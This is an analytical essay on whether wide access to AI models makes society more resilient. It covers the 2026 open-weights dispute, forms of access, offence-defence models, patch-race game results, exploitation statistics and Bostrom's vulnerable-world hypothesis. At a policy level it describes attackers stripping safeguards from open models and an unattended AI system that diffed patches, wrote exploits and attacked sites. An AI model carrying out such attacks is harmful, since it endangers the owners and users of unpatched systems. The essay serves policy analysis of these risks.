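# Does wide access to AI make society more resilient, or only together with governance?

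## What is claimed for wide access, and what counts as governance

Companies that build AI models have to decide who may use them. A company can sell the use of a model through its own website, offer it only to customers it has checked, or publish the model for anyone to download. In 2026 the American government began to take part in that decision too. Much of the argument about it concerns societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand, adapt to and recover from a shock such as a cyberattack or an epidemic. Some companies and writers hold that wide access to capable AI makes a society more resilient, because more people can then find and repair society's weak points. Others reply that wide access also includes attackers, and that access protects people only where it is supported by rules, trained staff and working institutions.

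### The dispute of summer 2026

On 8 June 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published a plan for the company. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) argues that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while "widely shared power makes societies more resilient, adaptable, and free", and concludes that access matters. On the same premise, it calls for public oversight, including an international organisation able to slow the most advanced development when resilience needs time to catch up. A footnote compares what AI requires to the seatbelts and traffic laws that made cars broadly useful.

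Their argument depends mostly on the premise about history, which they do not support. The one episode they describe at length, the arrival of electricity in American homes, is about living standards and has little bearing on how a society gets through a shock. They also leave out a step between access and power. A person who uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has access to a model, but OpenAI keeps the power to change it, price it or switch it off. Altman had been more guarded six weeks before. In *Our principles* (2026), he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would "have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience", empowerment being his word for letting people do as much as possible with AI. If the two can trade off, more access does not always bring more resilience.

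In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on downloadable Chinese models, as Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, which was free to download and rivalled the best American models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its site. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model once it has released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many teams with an open model will find and repair more flaws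 than a few would. They add that relying on a handful of closed providers makes each one a single point of failure for society.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had not signed. In his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, he rejects a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees that open models widen access, sharpen competition and give customers more control, but disputes that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and worries most about biology. He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

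The letter's signatories argue that defenders gain from openness. In his reply, Amodei denies that defenders gain more than attackers. The signatories never make that claim in those words, but their policy depends on it. If open weights helped attackers more than defenders, the gain for defenders would be no reason to release the weights, unless attackers could get the same capability elsewhere.

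The letter also draws a parallel with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often made code safer, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. Maintainers of open-source software can fix a flaw that a volunteer finds and release a new version. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. An attacker has good reason to keep the old copy. It is therefore reasonable to expect wide scrutiny to reveal a model's flaws, but not to eliminate them.

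Amodei's remedy is also incomplete, because a test before release measures only what a model can do. Who gains more from the model depends too on things outside it, such as how quickly a hospital installs security updates. Bengio and colleagues judge that test scores alone do not reliably predict either usefulness or risk in the real world.

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold, while Nvidia, the chip maker whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the letter, profits from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios explained in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the weekend. The Decoder's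 *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

Anthropic also had a grievance. The White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, meaning it was trained on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. The Next Web considered Anthropic the only company in the argument with a direct commercial injury. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among those who accused the firm of presenting its business model as safety. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American firms from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal. Because so many parties have a stake in the outcome, their interests are a poor guide to who is right.

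### Resilience, dual use and the forms of access

Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into the ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. In a cyberattack, for example, a company resists by requiring more than a password at login, absorbs the attack by isolating infected machines, recovers by rebuilding its systems from offline backups, and adapts by reporting the incident so that others can prepare. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) adds a transformative capacity, the ability to change the institutions themselves when they no longer work.

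Altman and Pachocki instead define AI resilience, in a footnote, as the organisations, systems and individuals that a society puts in place against disruption. Under that definition, access without institutions could never count as resilience, whatever the evidence showed. The word is better kept for society's ability to cope with disruption, which can be observed, for example in whether a hospital reopens its admissions desk the day after an attack.

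Bengio and colleagues count making a shock less likely as part of resisting it. This matters for any claim about wide access, because a release could help every victim recover faster and also multiply the attacks. A claim based only on faster recovery is therefore incomplete. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence that existing resilience measures work against harms from AI, so claims in either direction have little support.

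The difficulty arises because these capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves protection and harm. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps the owner repair it and an intruder exploit it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which a user can easily use to search for new toxins.

Forms of access differ mainly in what the developer can do after granting it. With hosted access, people use a model on its developer's servers, through an app or a program that sends requests. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or take the model offline for everyone. Dawn reported in *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* that in early June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans off its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Faced with the complexity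 of screening its users, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Shortly afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for its new model, GPT-5.6. This is vetted access, in which only approved users can use a stronger or less restricted hosted model.

Vetting no longer controls who can use a model if the approved users receive the model itself. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. A week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

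Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, run them and modify them, so there is nothing to leak. People often call such models open source, but The National (2026) distinguishes them from open-source models, which also come with the software and the development process behind them. Nobody can recall copies once they are downloaded. Users can strip out the safeguards more easily than with a hosted model, and the developer can see little of what they do. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but determined users will already have a copy.

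### How the question can answer itself

Whether wide access to AI makes society more resilient alone or only together with governance depends on how broadly one defines governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that govern AI, or should govern it, from research to use. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of the AI instruments of supranational bodies, counts testing, certification, incident reporting, workers' rights and AI literacy as governance.

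If governance means any process or norm around a tool, then a hospital that teaches its staff to install updates is practising governance, and so is a software project that requires two people to read every change. No tool has ever protected anyone without some such process or norm, so the claim that access works only with governance is true of every release, dangerous or harmless, and doesn't help anyone decide between them.

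"Access" can be defined just as broadly. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model that is available from one that is accessible, and they count the hardware, usable software and documentation people need as part of access. The distinction matters in practice. In early 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it on one's own machines took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. However, a definition this broad already includes the money and skill needed to use a model, which makes it trivial to claim that access is enough.

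Loose terms do more harm once they are written into law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the American export controls of the 1990s on "high-performance computers", which regulators first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that regulators had to revise the figure six times within a decade. A law that required "governance" before a release would have the opposite problem of being too vague, because any developer with a terms-of-use page could claim to comply.

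People who say "governance" in this debate usually mean one of three things. Some mean limits on access, which restrict who may use a capability, for what purposes, and after what checks. The June order to Anthropic was such a limit, and so is a developer's decision to withhold a model.

Others use "governance" to mean the staff, money, procedures and infrastructure without which access gives no protection. These are better called complements, and they add to what users can do. The signatories of the letter on Microsoft's site ask for two of them when they urge policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. Altman and Pachocki's footnote on driving treats limits and complements together, since driving licences keep some people off the road and road building lets more people drive. Someone who proposes to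 protect hospitals through "governance" might want to ban a tool or to pay for technicians, which are nearly opposite policies.

Public control over AI is separate from access to it and concerns who makes the decisions, whatever they decide. Seger and colleagues stress this point against companies that describe wide availability as "democratising" AI. A public that decides for itself may choose restriction, as it has with certain medicines and with laboratories that hold dangerous materials. If a parliament votes to withhold a model, that restriction is the democratic outcome. A firm can also give a model to hundreds of millions of people without consulting any of them, so wide access does not guarantee public control. Courts are part of public control too, since someone has to answer for the harm when a stranger modifies an open model and misuses it. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear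 who that should be.

The most useful definition of governance is the rules and institutions that decide who may use a capability, on what terms, and who answers for harm. It does not include complements to access, which are a separate category. With governance defined this way, evidence can help answer whether society would withstand shocks better if a particular capability reached particular users and nothing else changed. If it would not, the next questions are what is missing and whether anyone can supply it in time.

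### Four positions

Hardly anyone defends at length the view that access is enough. It appears mostly in short statements, such as Huang's post that "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and OpenAI president Greg Brockman's remark that "having more models is a good thing", both quoted by Forlini. The boldest version comes from the Journal of Democracy, a political journal that does not sell models. Its article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open-weight models as "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism". The view is most persuasive in this case because the attacker is a government, and a government may also control access to the models. It is less persuasive for a hospital defending itself against extortionists, because nobody suspects those who control access of siding with the attackers.

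Far more people hold that wide access works when combined with other measures. Nvidia takes this view when it writes at greater length. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announces an alliance of companies for open AI security tools, Nvidia opposes blanket restrictions but wants to "pair openness with strong safeguards", along with rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and fast repair. Altman and Pachocki hold a similar view but put more weight on public oversight.

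The academic case comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their later essay for the Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that keeping a capability from spreading is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes the defences across society. They admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, and they partly blame sclerosis in the federal government. This leaves open whether a release should wait if the resilience measures are late.

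Amodei would require models to be tested before they are widely released. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and he accepts that the tests would work only if they were global and included the Chinese government. In late July the Trump administration was close to finishing a milder, voluntary process in which companies submit their most advanced models for review before release. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that mandatory testing, like the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that Amodei also wants, favours whoever already owns the computing power. Amodei's exemption answers only part of that objection, because a newcomer whose model is capable enough to need testing would not be exempt.

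Others would restrict some capabilities outright. Seger and colleagues argue that few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from a drug-discovery tool, while its misuse could do severe harm, so a society might license a small number of users and distribute the medicines widely instead of the tool. They want the public to make this decision, not developers, though one of the five, Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, which sells closed models. The argument for licensing holds only while no one without a license has the tool.

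Most of these people hold more than one of the positions, depending on the model. Amodei is content to see harmless open models spread without conditions. Altman wants AI in as many hands as possible but concedes that resilience may sometimes have to come first. The positions depend more on the capability in question than on who is speaking, so anyone judging a proposal has to start with the capability. The first question is whether the tool helps attackers or defenders more. The second is whether one malicious user could cause the harm alone, because if so, an average advantage for defenders offers little reassurance. The third is whom a restriction would delay, given the other routes to the same capability, and the fourth is whether defenders have the means to turn access into protection. The answers make it possible to choose between hosted, vetted and open access, to decide who controls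 the tool and what to build alongside it, and to check afterwards whether the choice was right.

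## First test: does the same tool help attackers or defenders more?

A tool that finds software flaws can help both owners and intruders, so its effect on society depends on which of them it helps more. Scholars of war call this the offence-defence balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally describes as the relative ease of attacking and defending. For an AI capability, it means how much additional harm attackers can do with it compared with how much harm defenders can prevent with it.

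People use "offense-defense balance" for several things that can move in different directions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the temptation to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an operation, among others. If a tool doubled the number of break-ins and halved the damage from each, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whom it had helped. Anyone who says a model favours defenders should therefore say what they are measuring.

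### Why the answer can change as tools improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attackers and defenders can change when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. Older definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker had to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance was 3:1, and it would still be 3:1 if both sides doubled their spending. But a wall along half a border is worth much less than half of a complete wall, because the attacker can walk round the end. If doubling both sides' spending lets the defender finish the wall, the advantage moves to the defender.

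Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws, and attackers and defenders each find some of them at random. A flaw that attackers know about and defenders don't is a zero-day. The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attackers find multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defenders miss. When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly all the flaws the attackers find are zero-days. When both sides find most of the flaws, the defenders have usually found the ones the attackers know about. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

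Their formula counts a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, but attackers can still exploit it until someone fixes it. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much fixing matters. A program has 100 flaws. Each side finds a share x of them, independently of the other, and defenders fix a share r of the flaws they find. Attackers then know of 100·x flaws, and defenders have fixed a share r·x of those, so the number left open to attack is 100·x·(1 − r·x).

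| Share of found flaws that defenders fix | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (r = 1) | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% (r = 0.8) | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| Half (r = 0.5) | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

The top row shows Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, with exposure rising from 9 flaws to 25 and then falling back to 9. In general, exposure peaks when x reaches 1/(2r). If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, that peak lies at or beyond the point where both sides have found everything, so exposure never falls, however good the tools become. The middle row is perhaps the most realistic. Exposure falls after its peak, but if both sides find every flaw it settles at 20, more than twice the starting level.

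*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same objection without the arithmetic. The optimistic half of the scaling result assumes that companies invest in their defences, and where only the attacker invests, the attacker gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't claim the pattern is universal either. It appears when fully covering a weak point makes it safe and the defender can eventually cover them all. They think missile defence fails the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. Software whose owners leave a fifth of the known flaws open behaves in much the same way.

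Attackers and defenders who use the same AI model may well find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours the defender. In the toy model, complete overlap leaves 100·x·(1 − r) flaws open, which is none if defenders fix everything they find. If they fix half and each side finds 90%, 45 remain open instead of 49.5. Overlap therefore greatly helps defenders who fix nearly everything they find, but hardly helps the others. Programmers also keep adding flaws, which works against defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to have a decisive advantage in the long run only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones arrive.

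In the toy model, giving better tools only to defenders also always lowers exposure, even if they fix only some of the flaws they find. If attackers still find 10% of the flaws while defenders find 50%, exposure falls from 9 to 5 when defenders fix everything they find, and from 9.5 to 7.5 when they fix half.

### Whether a fix exists and can spread

A great deal therefore depends on r, which varies greatly from one field to another. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines it for research papers and code. They were writing after OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of mass-produced fake news. Critics of that decision pointed to computer security, where researchers publish the flaws they find so that others can fix them, and Shevlane and Dafoe asked when that argument holds.

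Published knowledge helps attackers only if they don't already have it and are able to use it, so it most helps those skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it. Working code helps weaker groups, and a model's weights help anyone who couldn't afford to train the model. An AI agent that carries out the whole task presumably extends the zone to even less skilled attackers.

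Defenders, too, need knowledge that is new and usable. Enough people must also work on a solution, an effective one must be possible, and it must be cheap to distribute. Software does well on all of these. A patch often takes only weeks to write, it removes the flaw completely, and the vendor can send it to users over the internet.

Publishing a flaw in locks can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no simple fix short of replacing the whole system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Some viruses are even harder to defend against. Nobody has managed to make a vaccine against HIV, for example. Uranium enrichment is the most extreme of these cases, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better bunkers.

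AI often interferes with the habits by which people trust each other, which are even harder to repair than a lock. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Software that detects fakes is only a partial answer. The researchers who built Grover, a generator of false news articles, found that after their detector removed the fakes it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch. To detect fake voices, a company would also have to monitor its staff's calls.

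Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so an unfavourable balance is not in itself a reason to withhold research. But their conclusion weakens the common argument from open-source software to open models, made in the open letter of July 2026, because software is the field where openness works best. Most of the hard evidence about AI and the offence-defence balance also comes from software. If equal access doesn't clearly help defenders there, it is unlikely to help them against a pathogen.

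### A race with a head start

Neither the toy model nor Shevlane and Dafoe's list accounts for timing, but in cybersecurity a great deal depends on whether defenders fix a flaw before attackers use it. Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure to give defenders a head start. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and publishes it after a deadline, usually 90 days. This protects people as long as attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime, and users install the patch faster than attackers can turn it into an attack. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI is undermining these conditions by making flaws easy to rediscover and patches quick to reverse-engineer. In their view, defenders now need to get the AI model before attackers do to keep their head start.

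The test is a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. It lasts 48 rounds, each representing one week. In each round, the defender and the attacker can each attempt one step on one flaw, and the AI model each side uses determines the step's chance of success.

The attacker has fewer steps to complete than the defender. An attacker who finds the flaw and builds an exploit (a working attack) can then strike every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it because a faulty update can do damage, and release it. Users then install the patch on about 11% of machines a week, so full protection takes nine more weeks however good the AI is. Releasing the patch also gives the attacker a second way to find the flaw, by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

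The lab moves first by choosing a release window, the number of rounds during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is a public release. Under an embargo, neither side gets the new model. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from its last round, assuming both sides play as well as they can.

The chances of success are Landolt and colleagues' estimates for five successive models. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a side has a 7% chance of finding a flaw in a given week, so finding one takes about 14 weeks on average (1/0.07). Adding up the average times for each step gives the expected length of each path. The table below shows these totals, which Landolt and colleagues do not report.

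| Model that both sides use | Rounds to a working exploit | Rounds to a shipped patch | Rounds to turn a shipped patch into an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 | 17 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 | 3 |

With GPT-4o, the patch ships about four rounds before the exploit is ready. With Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, the exploit is ready three rounds before the patch ships. Both sides have become much faster, but the attacker has gained more. The largest change was between the last two models in the table, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, when the weekly chance of building an exploit rose from 14% to 26% and the chance of writing a patch rose from 24% to 31%.

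The last column matters because users take nine weeks to install a patch. An attacker with GPT-4o needs about 17 rounds to turn the patch into an exploit, and by then everyone has installed it. An attacker with Mythos Preview needs between three and four rounds, and by then only about 38% of machines have the patch, so the attacker can use the defender's own fix to break into the rest.

When both sides have the same model throughout the game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, but the defender's losses fall slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, where one unit is a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. Presumably the extra attacks hit fewer machines, since patches also ship sooner. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster but stay where they are. Whether equal access appears to make things worse therefore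 depends on whether one counts attacks or damage.

A defender-first release, which gives defenders a capability before the public gets it, does better on both counts. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, losses fall from 13.22 to 9.47 and attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26. Delay costs the lab money, so it won't withhold the model indefinitely. Under the costs Landolt and colleagues assume, the lab's best delay is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which achieves most of the gain and lowers attack frequency to 0.27.

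### How far to trust the model

The game's set-up nearly guarantees that a head start helps the defender. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses, so weakening one player can hardly hurt the other. The more informative results are the size of the effect and the finding that equal improvement barely helps the defender. Both depend on the estimated chances of success.

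Those chances are a language model's estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, showed each role published benchmark results, and asked for the chance that each step would succeed in a given week. They then redrew the estimates at random within the range over which the roles disagreed, 150 times for each new model, and a defender-first release came out best in 80% to 95% of the draws. This is a fair test of whether small errors matter but a poor test of shared errors, because one model playing five roles is likely to make the same mistakes in each. The attacker's lead with Opus 4.5 is less than one round, so the exact point at which attackers pull ahead could easily be wrong.

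The game also has at most three flaws, because the calculation grows too quickly with more. Going from one flaw to two doubles the best window from 12 rounds to 24, which makes it hard to predict what would happen with thousands. Real AI agents can work on many flaws at once, and it isn't clear whether that would help attackers, who need only one way in, or defenders, who have to close them all. Landolt and colleagues describe their figures in weeks as approximate and unvalidated. Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, which suggests that it didn't need ten weeks per patch.

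Some of the simplifications make the attacker too strong. For example, attacking has no downside for it, so it attacks whenever it can. Others make the defender too strong, since the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. The assumption that favors the defender most is that the attacker has no other source of a comparable model during the window. The section on the third test covers how realistic that is. The 168 days is also not a recommendation. No public data show how much a lab loses by delaying, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value within the range where the model's result is neither immediate release nor indefinite delay.

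Their sensitivity analysis may be more useful than the window itself for judging a proposal. The outcome depends most on how quickly defenders can write and test patches. It depends least on how quickly attackers can reverse-engineer a patch, because an attacker who is slow at that can take the other route. If users installed patches within two to three weeks instead of nine, attackers could no longer succeed by reverse-engineering them. These improvements don't require restricting anyone's access to a model.

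### What attackers did in 2026

The first half of 2026 looked reassuring. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, from the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 45% more publicly disclosed flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. OODA Loop's *Hackers learn in real time as agentic AI drives 36% uptick* cites similar figures from Beazley Security for the second quarter, when disclosures rose by 36% and confirmed exploitation by 10%. Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws he traced to AI-assisted research, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. He concluded that stronger models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. VulnCheck sells information about threats and has no obvious reason to play them down, which counts in favour of his conclusion.

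Still, the falling share of exploited flaws is less reassuring than it seems, because it fell as disclosures soared. A hospital that criminals enter through one flaw is no better off because researchers disclosed thousands of others that nobody attacked. The number of exploited flaws rose, and the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity adds that such evidence often surfaces months after disclosure, so the count for the spring was bound to grow.

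Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 onwards. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from fewer than 11 to nearly 18. The number of exploited flaws they rated as high risk rose from 28 to 75 over the same periods. VulnCheck listed far more exploited flaws, 495 in half a year, many of them in add-ons for the website software WordPress. The two totals are not comparable, but both series are rising.

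Google's figures also allow a rough check on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, because their model predicts the number of zero-days. Attackers used about 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. If AI caused the increase, software is still on the rising part of the curve, where better tools for everyone help attackers more than defenders. But AI's role is very uncertain, because security teams may have become better at noticing zero-day attacks. The count also leaves out any flaws that attackers hold but haven't used.

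The better evidence of AI's influence concerns n-days, which are flaws that already have a patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks most of the growth in exploitation came from these. Its researchers said attackers might be using language models to analyse patches and announcements, and in November they found a case. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a server its operator had left open to the internet. The software on it compared versions of popular website programs before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version. No human approved any of the steps. This is the attacker's second path in Landolt and colleagues' game. A single server with an unknown operator shows that the method works, but not that it is common.

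Attackers can also exploit flaws that defenders discover. An AI agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a product that companies use for remote access to their computers. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more within a week. Half of the flaws that Google believes AI discovered let an intruder run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers attribute this largely to people's tendency to use AI agents on the most sensitive software.

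CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* quotes an estimate from Google's annual *M-Trends* report that the average time to exploit a new flaw has dropped from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days. This means attacks now begin on average a week before the patch exists. But the same edition of *M-Trends*, as Hindustan Times notes, did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so most of the drop seems to have other causes.

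Experts who reason from the nature of the work rather than from these counts also disagree. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will gain in the near term, because AI speeds up reconnaissance and the search for flaws more easily than checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches. It says the balance could shift towards defenders over the longer term, provided they keep investing. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to favour defence because it is good at detection and poor at deception. His argument seems strongest for espionage, where an intruder has to stay hidden for months. It is weaker for the software on that open server, which depended on reaching a website before its owner installed an update.

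According to the National Academies, there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence or to track how they change. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the world's software, so nobody can say how far along the curve it is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that asking how to push the balance towards defence may be more useful than asking which side is ahead. At the end of 2026, it is sensible to assume that releasing a tool that finds software flaws to everyone at once will bring more attacks at first. Whether it also brings more damage depends on how quickly the people responsible for the software can test repairs and get them installed.

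## Second test: is one malicious user enough to cause the harm?

To judge whether a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers or defenders more, people compare totals. If the tool led to a thousand extra break-ins but prevented two thousand, society would be better off, and most of the victims could rebuild their systems. Totals are a poor guide when one successful attack could kill millions of people, because the catastrophe would happen even if defenders stopped every other attempt.

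### How separate efforts combine

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can also equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). Wide access to an AI tool has a different effect under each rule.

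The sum is a fair description of many people checking open-source code. Each finds some flaws, so giving more people a better tool means more flaws are found, although the gain shrinks as people start finding the same ones. The companies that signed the open letter of July 2026 had this kind of work in mind.

Patching connected systems is closer to a weakest-link problem. If several hospitals share a network and an intruder who gets into one can move on to the others, the group is only about as safe as its worst-maintained member. Giving the big teaching hospital a better tool changes very little. Wide access helps only if it reaches the worst-maintained member, such as a small clinic, and somebody there has time to use it.

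In Hirshleifer's theory, people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because nobody can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. This is mildly encouraging about people's motives, but a clinic with no technician may be willing to install an update and still not manage it.

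Developing a vaccine follows the best-shot rule. Once one team has a vaccine that works, it hardly matters that the others failed. A good tool is therefore very valuable in the hands of the few teams that have laboratories and can run trials, but giving it to anyone else adds little protection. Nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, which is a reason to give the tool to a hundred teams, but not much reason to give it to ten million people. Hirshleifer also found that people neglect the public good most under this rule, presumably because everyone is tempted to wait for someone else. A government that wants a vaccine may have to pay for one even if it makes the tool widely available.

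Hirshleifer was writing about goods, but the best-shot rule also describes some harms. If releasing a pathogen once is enough to start a pandemic, the damage depends on the most successful attacker, even if all the others fail. Wide access to AI then increases both the number of people who might develop a vaccine and the number who might start a pandemic.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the extreme version of this problem. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

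Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and that extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

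Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable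 to be confident that it is false.

The most useful part of the paper for judging an AI release may be its comparison of two imaginary teams, each with five semi-skilled people working for a year. One team produces a single small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where that was possible. The other team produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He expects civilisation would probably last only a few years in a world like that, because one such team would be enough. Both tasks are equally hard, so deciding whether a capability is safe to spread requires weighing its difficulty against the damage that one success would do.

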